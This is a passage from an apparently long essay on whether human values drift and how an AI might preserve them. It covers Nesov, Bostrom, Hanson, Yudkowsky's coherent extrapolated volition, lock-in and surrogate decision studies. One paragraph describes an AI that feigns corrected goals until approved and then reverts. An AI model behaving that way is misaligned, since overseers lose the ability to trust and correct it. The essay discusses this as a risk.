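Slowing the changes down only postpones the loss. If every shift were a tenth of its usual size, s, an uncorrected society would still typically be 10s from its starting point after 10,000 steps. Even a weak correction achieves more. With full-size shifts, removing one hundredth of the deviation at each step keeps the typical distance near 7s indefinitely.

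Nesov expressed the same idea in words. He said a system is stable at a point if it corrects small deviations and so stays close to that point indefinitely, provided nothing disturbs it too much. This kind of stability is local, like that of a marble in a bowl, which rolls back after a nudge but not after a blow that sends it over the rim. A society might likewise recover from a change of fashion or government but not from the ability to edit its members' brains.

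The correction also has to aim at a fixed target. If parents undo half of every change their children make, each generation still starts where the previous one ended up, so the drift is half as fast but never levels off.

Nesov's opponent asked how he could know that human preference has no stable point. It hasn't settled yet, but that is weak evidence that it never will. Nesov answered that the people in charge after a change would have no motive to reverse it. This rules out corrections that depend on someone wanting the old preference back, but human biology can correct a change without that. Suppose a commune abolishes family affection and teaches its children to despise it. The next babies will be born with the same need for affection, and the commune will have to start again with each of them. Inborn drives therefore give human values something like a fixed target, at least until people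 can alter the drives.

People can also arrange a correction before they change. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which someone about to modify his own mind gives trusted others the power to reverse the modification if they think he wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. They can then reverse it even if he no longer wants to change back. This is much harder for a whole society, since the trusted others would have to stay the same while everyone around them changed.

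### What competition does to values

Random shifts partly cancel, but a steady push in one direction adds up. After 100 steps, a push of only a tenth of s per step moves a preference by 10 × s, about as far as random shifts would. After 10,000 steps, it moves the preference by 1,000 × s, ten times as far as random shifts would. Several writers think competition creates such a push.

Bostrom argues that human desires are poorly adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and very few men do. If technology and society stood still, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Cultural change might have the same effect sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and averages nine children per woman.

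Minds that can copy themselves would face this pressure much more strongly, because their numbers could double in days. Any that cared only about multiplying would soon outnumber the rest. The others might die out, or survive as a shrinking minority while their rivals used up the universe's matter and energy. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters. He doesn't think anyone could prevent them by keeping such minds from arising, since some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change the incentives, for instance by taxing minds that outsource themselves and subsidizing those that keep a human kind of life. A country that did this alone would fall behind its neighbours, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. But he sees no strong reason to assume that competition will go this way, or that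 it won't.

Sotala illustrates the danger with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or do anything except get copied, and the shortest copied fastest. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220. Sotala fears that technology will free people from their old constraints in the same way, and that whoever discards the most of their human traits will win.

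The experiment is an extreme case, however, because the strands had no use for one another. People do need one another, and Beren Millidge (2025) builds his account of human values on this fact. In a talk to a San Diego workshop on life after human-level AI, he argued that competition produced these values. Groups whose members cooperate defeat people who fight alone, so affection and friendship help people compete. Anger helps because it leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity helps because it leads them to explore and find things. Abstract ideals such as duty and justice are later refinements that societies use to teach cooperation to people who were not born knowing about it. Millidge also denies that fierce competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others, because when one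 becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it.

On this account, competition corrects drift in values, so values wander when competition is relaxed. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's worry. It also means that people would have to preserve less detail, because the same pressures could produce similar values again. One commenter replied that evolution could have made a creature sociable in many other ways. It might have produced tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

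Millidge lists the conditions his mechanism needs. The competitors must be roughly equal in power, gain from trade, remember who cheated, and be unable to calculate the best moment to betray each other. He admits that AIs might not meet these conditions. They might read each other's minds or merge, and one of them might become stronger than all the rest together. They would then not need anything like human honesty or justice.

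Millidge explains how something like human preferences might arise again among machines, but it doesn't follow that people would benefit. Even if trust and friendship did evolve again among machines, they might not extend to people. Another commenter compared such machines to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

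### Hanson's worry about culture

Hanson also thinks that values go astray when selection is weak. He was fairly relaxed about changing values when he argued with Nesov's side, but by 2024 he was telling an audience he was "scared", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of his talk. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs, and their neighbours took over the land. Today, he argues, a single elite culture sets norms almost everywhere, activists change those norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures hardly ever die.

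Hanson exempts technology and business methods because individuals can vary these and copy whatever works. He is concerned with norms that people can't easily defy on their own, such as how many children to have. He thinks some changes in these norms are random, while others follow a predictable path back to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Falling birth rates are his best evidence, and he is more tentative about mental illness, overspending on education and the other trends he mentions.

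Hanson expects small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to take over within a few centuries. At that rate, a group would double fifteen times in 300 years and become about 33,000 times as large. This projection assumes that the group keeps its birth rate and its young people as it grows from a small minority into most of the world's population. Hanson also expects these groups to become rich and peaceful, and then to start drifting too.

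This loss differs from the one Nesov feared, because Hanson asks whether a culture can keep itself going, not whether the future will be good by the standard of human preference. Many people would call more democracy and less war an improvement, even if it came from a failure of selection. Hanson replies that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need to make sure they have descendants. That makes survival necessary for keeping a preference, but not sufficient, since a culture could survive by giving up everything its founders cared about.

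To correct the drift deliberately, Hanson proposes in *the end of culture* that people first learn to track and steer cultural change in companies, perhaps with prediction markets, because decaying culture is now the main way firms lose value. If this worked, governments might try it on a larger scale, though he thinks they would probably have to become more competent first. Such steering would supply the correction that Nesov thought was missing, but Hanson would aim it at survival, and anyone who wanted to preserve human preference would have to steer toward a different goal.

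### Evidence that values change

Little direct evidence exists about how values drift over centuries. Modern opinion polling is less than a hundred years old, and even a perfect series of polls would only show how people's stated preferences had changed.

Historical evidence goes back further but is harder to interpret. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same amount of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should.

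This shows that people can lose control of their future, but not that their preference changed. Hunter-gatherers who took up the plough to avoid starving may have hated it. Assadi thinks that competition can also change what people value, and that people who later get a chance to choose the future will choose with those changed values. In an online discussion of the same question, one participant argued that the new technology and economy largely caused the changes in values that came with farming. Another pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. If that difference came from chance and custom, nothing seems to have erased it, which modestly supports Nesov's view.

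In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They also overpaid for future opportunities to indulge their current tastes.

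In the study that Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years* describes, people filled in questionnaires either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers then compared the forecasts of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, those of 19-year-olds with those of 29-year-olds, and so on. If the older group remembered more change than the younger group predicted, they inferred that the younger group had underestimated how much it would change.

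Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories instead of measuring how much people changed. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the gap will appear even when 18-year-olds forecast perfectly. SciTechDaily reports another explanation, that people may be reluctant to predict what they can't know. A woman who expects her views to change but doesn't know in which direction can sensibly answer as she would today. But the psychologist Leaf Van Boven points out that people don't make the same mistake about others.

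Even if the illusion is real, we can infer little from it about societies. If everyone in every generation became more cautious between the ages of twenty and fifty, each person would change while the society stayed the same. But the study does give people a reason to distrust the feeling that their present values are final, and this matters to anyone who plans to fix those values permanently.

This evidence also has a more basic problem. When Nesov's opponent mentioned that his own preferences had changed over the years, Nesov replied that these changes might be surface reactions to new surroundings and knowledge, and that preference on reflection was something else. The reply is consistent, but if visible changes in people's values need not be changes in their preference, then history can't show that human preference drifts. It might have stayed the same since the Stone Age while people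 slowly worked out what it was.

### Change as improvement

The opponent also objected that human preferences had changed over the centuries, and he didn't think anyone was arguing that this was bad. Nesov answered that the earlier self would still have wanted to keep its preference, just as the present self wants to keep its own.

A Roman slave-owner's distant descendants condemn slavery. If he would have condemned it too after unlimited reflection, his preference never changed, and his descendants only discovered what it was. If he would still have approved of it, he lost something by his own standards, and his descendants are glad he did.

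Nesov's reply is correct about the second case, but the Roman could have used it to argue for making slavery permanent. People today will say that they are right and he was wrong, but he would have made the same claim against them. So the reply gives every generation a reason to preserve its own preference but doesn't show that the preference is worth preserving. Someone who suspects that she, like the Roman, may be wrong about something she can't yet see has reason to leave later generations room to disagree with her.

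The reply fails completely when people want to learn. Suppose a woman thinks that the suffering of fish doesn't matter, but wants to know if she is wrong and to care about it if she is. If good evidence later convinces her that it matters, her values change in a way she approved of beforehand. This isn't value drift, which is a change that one would not have endorsed beforehand.

But she hasn't consented to every kind of change. She wants to be persuaded by evidence and argument, not changed by advertising, hunger, or the fact that people who despise fish have larger families. Most of the selection that Bostrom and Hanson describe would count as drift even for people who are eager to learn, because it changes who is alive and who is rich without persuading anyone.

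It is also not enough for her to approve of each step. Sotala imagines someone who is having a bad day and adjusts his brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so he adjusts it again. Each version of him approves of the next, but the original would have been horrified by the blissful, inert person he finally becomes. Gradual persuasion could follow the same pattern. A preference for learning therefore has to cover where the learning may lead, or who judges the overall change.

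Perhaps people would accept a range of outcomes. A grandfather may want his grandchildren to make up their own minds about religion and politics, but not to become torturers. In the model above, someone who tolerates any deviation up to 10s can expect uncorrected drift to reach that limit in about 100 steps, or about 400 if he tolerates twice as much. Tolerance removes much of what Nesov would have counted as loss and delays the rest. But unless something keeps his descendants within the range, they will probably leave it eventually.

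### Emulated and enhanced people as carriers

Emulation is an attractive way to carry human preference into the future because a working emulation should want roughly what the scanned person wanted, whereas an AI designed from scratch could want almost anything. At the moment of copying, a perfect emulation would pass Nesov's test for sharing a preference, as any exact duplicate does.

After the scan, an emulation would drift as people do, because the scan would also copy the human lack of reflective consistency. It might also drift faster. An emulation that ran a hundred times as fast as a brain would live through a century in a year. By the square-root rule, it would typically drift ten times as far as biological people in the same number of calendar years. The competition that Bostrom describes would also favour the emulations most willing to copy themselves and to give up whatever was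 unprofitable.

Hanson sees an advantage in this. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he expects emulations and human-level AIs to multiply until their wages fall to subsistence level, which would bring back the strong selection that biological people have escaped. He thinks humanity should accept changes in these minds' values if they are about as large as the changes human values would have gone through without them, even if they happen sooner. This would hardly reassure someone who wants to stop value drift, because it treats the drift of biological people as the acceptable standard.

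On the other hand, digital minds could be corrected in ways that people can't. Assadi points out that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Software need not age, and its owners can store an exact copy and restore it if the running version goes wrong. He is writing about AI, but the same methods could work for emulations. Bostrom imagines someone who appoints a copy of himself to supervise his enhancement, with the power to undo the changes within a set time. Much longer lives might give biological people part of the same benefit. But then, as Assadi notes, leaders could stay in power indefinitely, so the values that lasted would be largely theirs.

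None of this protects a careful emulation from careless competitors. If it uses its resources to check itself against an old copy while its rivals use theirs to grow, the rivals will probably win. Emulation may therefore be only a temporary stage. One defender treated it as one, and thought it would probably improve the chances of reaching a good permanent state. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that the research could hasten other powerful AI or help people build less safe kinds. It also says that researchers will probably emulate simpler animals first, which would give society some warning.

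Hanson also objects to using AI as the carrier. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that market competition among AIs will produce cultures that can sustain themselves, and he fears that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. One commenter asked why anyone would want such cultures, since their obvious way to adapt would be to cut people out. Hanson's fear is reasonable if the AI follows whatever norms people hold at the time, because it would then drift along with them. Nesov's proposal avoids this drift by tying the AI to human preference as it was at the start.

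But the AI would have to keep that preference through all its own improvements. A commenter on Hanson's post about digital minds pointed out that a self-improving machine faces the same problem as its makers. If it doesn't know how to build a successor that shares its goals, it must either risk losing them or stop improving itself. So an AI is a better carrier than an emulated person only if someone has worked out how to make it reflectively consistent.

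## How an AI could preserve preferences that are meant to grow

A reflectively consistent AI would keep whatever preference it started with, so its builders would have to give it the right one. Nesov used his comparison with a program translator to argue that they could do this without understanding human preference.

### Passing on what nobody understands

Suppose a programmer wants to move an old program to a new kind of computer. The old computer has only a few basic instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "if the result is zero, jump to line 40". For each instruction, the programmer finds a short series of steps that has the same effect on the new computer. If the two computers start in matching states, and every translated instruction keeps them matching, they will still match after any number of instructions. If the old program is a search that may never end, the programmer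 can translate it without knowing whether it will, because the translated program will stop if and only if the original would.

In the thread under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, Nesov argued that human preference may be as complicated as a giant program while the method for transferring it is simple enough to check. The builders would give the AI their requirements for the future in the form people already have them, and the AI would work out what these imply. Stuart Armstrong later divided the work similarly in his research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he leaves most of the work of inferring human preferences to the AI, while people supply the right assumptions, definitions and learning method.

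rwallace thought it naive to expect any enormously complex system to work the first time. Nesov replied that a translator need not be complex. Some programming languages have so few rules that one could write a perfectly correct translator between them and test it only on small examples. He mentioned the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computation with a handful of rules. rwallace answered that anyone who tries to use the lambda calculus for real work, even in abstract mathematics, meets enough problems to give up this hope. Nesov blamed such failures on languages that nobody had specified clearly. By that standard, rwallace said, nothing in the world is well specified.

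Nesov is right about the logic, since the step-by-step argument covers programs of any length. But it covers only instructions that someone has defined, and a brain, unlike a computer, doesn't come with a manual that defines them.

Nobody yet knows which part of a person corresponds to the program. Another commenter in the thread described evolution as a control box that influences people's goals without determining them. If evolution had given people the goal of eating nice food, he said, nobody would go on a diet. The "program" of a woman on a diet might be the box that rewards her for eating cake, the goal she has formed in spite of it, or both.

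Translating ordinary software means copying everything, including the errors, so a perfect translation of a smoker would smoke. Nesov wanted an AI that acts on the smoker's preference better than the smoker does, so it would have to copy only some of what goes on in his head. One LessWrong commenter asked how, even with a complete map of someone's neurons and a simulator that predicts everything he would do, one could derive a ranking of outcomes. Nesov's analogy shows that people can copy something without understanding it, but they first have to know what to copy.

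### The growth dilemma

Goetz thought that even a successful transfer would be a mistake. He argued that the things people value most, such as love, evolved recently and depend on the range of experiences that human brains can have. Minds with a wider range would develop new values, and an AI that preserved human values could block these for ever. The AI could instead preserve something general enough to include the new values, but this would have to be even vaguer than "seek pleasure and avoid pain", so there would be little point in preserving it.

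One commenter answered that the AI could allow some new values and not others. Goetz asked what the AI would then be preserving, since nobody could describe it in terms of present human experience. Nesov replied, much as he had to rwallace, that a preference includes a view about how values should develop. He added that some kinds of growth are better than others, so a description of the good kinds would not be empty.

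A fixed rule can govern endless change. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The sequence never repeats a number, but the rule stays the same and excludes other continuations, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 9. A preference could likewise stay fixed while ranking whole histories of changing values. Goetz overlooks this possibility in his dilemma, but he was right to ask for the rule. Saying that values should grow as people would want on reflection is a little like saying that the sequence should continue correctly without giving the rule for continuing it.

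Imagine a city where nearly all free citizens think slavery is natural. Its engineers can build an AI that will forever enforce a single rule about how values may change. In one future, the citizens learn what slaves' lives are like and abolish slavery. In another, the owners drug their slaves into contentment, and slavery spreads because nobody objects any more.

| Rule the AI enforces | Abolition through testimony | Contentment through drugs |
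|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone's present values | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow any change in values | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow changes that come from information and argument, but not from drugs or force | Allowed | Blocked |

The rule about information and argument has content, because it treats the two futures differently. It doesn't mention slavery, so engineers who approved of slavery could still have written it. But it permits abolition without guaranteeing it, since slavery will continue if the citizens listen to the slaves and remain unmoved. Someone also had to decide that argument is a good way to change people's minds and drugs are a bad one. Nesov would leave this decision to reflection too, so his reply needs an account of how reflection should work.

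### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already tried to give such an account. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. His decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out the volition of humankind, which he defined as what we would wish under several conditions:

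- If we "knew more". Fred would ask for box B.
- If we "thought faster". Fred plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- If we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
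- If we "had grown up farther together". The AI should predict how people would develop while talking to and influencing one another, not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.
- Where the prediction "converges rather than diverges". If the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open.
- Where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The AI should act on strong agreement, and opposition weakens the case for acting.
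- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before asking what Fred wants, the AI asks which of his desires he would want it to take into account.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The AI's procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky used three measures of how far to trust a prediction of someone's volition. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, ranging from short if he would readily agree to long if he would find it incomprehensible.

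The AI would give a wish more weight if more people shared it, felt strongly about it or had a settled philosophy behind it, and it would give muddled opposition less weight. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula, but one could multiply the number of people by the strength of their preference. In a group of a hundred, sixty people with a preference of strength 1 would total 60, and ten with an opposing preference of strength 9 would total 90.

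He also wanted the AI to listen more readily to "no" than to "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. When the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

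Yudkowsky partly changed his mind about these rules while he was writing. If every change needed broad agreement, people might be unable to replace a bad first version, and a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He decided that the rules might suit the world people eventually chose to live in, but belonged in the first version only if they didn't make that version too hard to change.

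He wanted the AI to allow for moral growth because people today may be doing something that their descendants will see as we see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The AI would look for such regrets in advance and act on them. He also wanted humankind to stay in charge of its own destiny. People's actual decisions would count for something from the start, and as people grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions. The system would then turn into direct voting. Until then, however, the AI could overrule their decisions, and people would depend on its judgment about when they were ready.

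Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants to run next, and did not intend it as a permanent government. The answer might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" and time to grow up, rather than a machine that did humanity's work for it. The AI could therefore look for help that was good enough across a range of possible volitions, without having to find the single best future. Nesov's singleton, which sounds more permanent, would also step aside if human preference favoured that.

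The first procedure could still produce a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. In the imaginary city, a similar majority could keep its slaves. He admitted that this was a real possibility but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because programmers who wrote in their own moral views would be taking over the world. He thought that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. His refusal is consistent with his other principles, but it leaves a minority with little protection if the extrapolation goes badly.

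### What a mistake would cost

An AI that guards its preference will also guard a mistaken one. This kind of stability can be good or disastrous, depending on the preference. Nesov could therefore praise it while fearing that a small mistake in programming an AI's goals would lead it to recycle people into paperclips, though rwallace thought he was contradicting himself. But builders must be more certain that a preference is right when it will be harder to change.

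Nesov did not think people could find this out by experiment. In the *pseudofriendliness* thread, he warned that a sufficiently intelligent AI might act as though people had corrected its goals if it expected them to judge it by its behaviour. Once they approved it, it could return to its original goals. He also believed that people would not recognise their own preference if they saw it, in which case they couldn't compare the AI's preference with it.

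More recent writers call this danger "lock-in", and often discuss it in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if how it will turn out is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and points out that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of past events.

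Lock-in in this sense allows for change. The number sequence above is locked in once someone has fixed the first two numbers and the rule, even though every number differs from the last. MacAskill explicitly includes values that contain a rule for their own revision. An AI that let human values grow in the way Nesov wanted would therefore still lock in a rule for their growth, and that rule could last just as long if it were a bad one.

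MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it the authority to do so, and keep copies in several places. As the working versions learned and changed, the power would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American Constitution. The method would help stop an AI from losing its goals as it develops, but if the original contained a mistake, checking against it would preserve the mistake.

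Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because old scientists die and younger ones take their place, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of moral progress. If people could design their successors' preferences, they might lose this source of new ideas. The slaveholders in the imaginary city, for example, could lock in their views just by designing children who agreed with them.

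MacAskill's personal judgment is that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson is sceptical of MacAskill's earlier arguments about lock-in, because a power would have to keep its own values stable and also impose them everywhere for ever. He thinks only a sudden leap by one AI seems remotely capable of this, and he doubts it will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. If Hanson is right that lock-in is this difficult, an AI's mistakes may be easier to undo, but a Friendly AI's protection of human preference would also be less secure.

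### Checks before the handover

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI took over. But even a good future might shock the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. A judge with similar blind spots could reject a future because its morals had improved.

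An unreliable judge can still be useful. Suppose 50 out of 100 proposed AIs are good, and the judge approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. He will approve 30 good AIs and 5 bad ones, so an approved AI has an 86% chance of being good, compared with 50% before. But he will also reject 20 good ones. This does little harm if the builders can try again, but a great deal if someone more careless is about to finish first.

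Repeated attempts are a problem because programmers who keep trying until they like the result are choosing the future themselves. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He would not have let the programmers steer a running system, but he would have let them turn it off at any point before the final decision.

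Builders could also ask more people. On LessWrong, one participant proposed a program that would print what the AI would do in various situations, so that a sample of people could say whether they endorsed it. Another objected that the program might predict a wonderful world and the AI might then create an awful one. Even if the AI had correctly worked out what people want, he saw no reason to think they would recognise it as what they want. He imagined some agreeing at once, others giving in because they felt unable to argue with a computer, and others protesting that what they held most sacred was missing.

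The first participant wanted active enthusiasm and would have counted acquiescence as a refusal. This would protect people who go along only because they feel outmatched by the AI. But the more an AI reflects on people's behalf, the more of their errors it can remove, and the less likely their present selves are to endorse the result.

Simulated people who had time to learn and reflect might be better judges. Coherent extrapolated volition already includes something like this, since the AI changes its plans if it predicts that people's future selves would object. These judges should be harder to shock than Americans in 1800, but their approval is only as reliable as the predictions. A faulty method might produce both a bad plan and simulated people who approve of it. Yudkowsky also warned that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Forbidding such detail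 could bias the predictions, possibly on the question of which simulations are conscious.

rwallace wanted to build AI in stages instead. He suggested starting with the five most annoyingly stupid mistakes that one's computer and favourite websites regularly make, and working out how to build something that understands enough to avoid them. Developers would work on what the machine does together with how it does it, so that by the time they trusted it to act in the outside world, it would already have many built-in constraints. He wanted it to share the ethical constraints he saw in people, and to be more tentative where it was more likely to be wrong.

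Building in stages lets people find mistakes while they are still easy to fix, without having to judge the whole future at once. It offers less protection against an AI that behaves well only until people release it, because success on small tasks may not show what it would do with power that nobody could take back. Yudkowsky also expected programmers to spend years testing and improving his initial dynamic, but he thought there would eventually be a last decision, after which they would have no special role. rwallace's method works best if there is never a last decision and people can keep correcting the machine.

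In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill also proposes keeping some decisions open, including through "explicitly temporary commitments." He cautions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that his suggestions are only potential actions and have not been deeply vetted. One such commitment might be a rule that an AI enforces for fifty years, after which it lapses unless people renew it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken rule, but it would also limit the protection against value drift, because people would decide whether to renew the rule based on the values they held by then.

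## Acting on a person's predicted preferences: evidence from patients and simulated respondents

Yudkowsky's AI would sometimes overrule people's decisions because it predicted they would want something else on reflection. No such AI exists, so nobody can test how well it would do this. But when a patient can't decide, families and doctors already act on predictions of what the patient would want, and researchers have measured how often those predictions are right. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models' predictions of how particular people would answer questions.

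### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Suppose a woman in a coma needs dialysis and never told anyone whether she would want it. In most American states, her doctors will turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Under the rule of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what she would have chosen, not what he or she would prefer. The patient is both the source and the beneficiary of the preference, and the surrogate is its carrier.

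According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, substituted judgment is the second of three rules for surrogates. If the patient left an advance directive, a statement of the treatment she would want, the surrogate should follow it. If she didn't, he should use substituted judgment, and if he knows too little about her preferences for that, he should choose what is best for her. Surrogates often face such decisions because at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units result from a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

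*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. Nesov's proposal has the same two parts, and evidence about accuracy is relevant only to the factual question.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in situations where they could no longer decide, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one situation, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. The studies covered 151 situations and 2,595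 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

A surrogate with a 68% chance of being right about each of ten independent decisions would get all ten right only about 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). To have an even chance of a perfect score, he would need to be right about 93% of the time on each decision. Real decisions aren't independent, because a man who knows that his wife hates being attached to machines may get several right for the same reason. This makes a perfect score more likely, but he will still get about three in ten wrong on average. A singleton would make far more than ten decisions, and one misunderstanding could affect many of them.

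The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how much patients' preferences differ. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. The surrogates were right about 192 of the patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it.

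A statistic called kappa corrects for this. Surrogates who said "yes" equally often but at random would have matched the patients in 95.1% of pairs (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is the improvement on this figure divided by the largest possible improvement:

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Over four such choices, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18 and was once slightly below zero. Five refusals are too few to show that surrogates generally fail to recognise unusual patients. But a surrogate can clearly reach a high rate of agreement by knowing what most people want, without knowing much about the patient.

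The evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients helps surrogates predict their preferences. In the 2006 review, surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median agreement of 71%, includes two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after such discussions. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which the only apparent effect of talking was that surrogates said "I don't know" less often, which suggests that they became more willing to answer but no more accurate.

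Surrogates may also rely on their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships what they would choose at the end of life and what their partners would choose. Participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves. This can be a sensible guess, because couples are often alike. But when partners differ, the surrogate substitutes his own preference for his partner's, even though he is sincerely trying to follow hers.

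### Predicting from similar patients

A statistical rule might predict a patient's wishes as well as a surrogate who mostly knows what people in general want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, used American opinion surveys to devise a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule contains no information about the individual, but it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases.

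The surrogates did better here than their overall 68%, probably because these situations were easier. The rule also had some help. Many of the situations gave no probabilities, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when a description sounded bleak and acceptance when it sounded hopeful.

Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes, experiences and choices in imaginary medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. For example, if 90% of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia during advanced Alzheimer's disease, he probably would too. But the prediction would be wrong for the other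 10%, and identifying those patients would require more information.

In the interviews reported in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had served as surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided on the basis of the patient's best interests. They rejected the moral claim behind substituted judgment, that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't change their minds. Many of the 26 also thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Patients may disagree. In one study, only 21.8% still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

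### Predicting from the patient's own words

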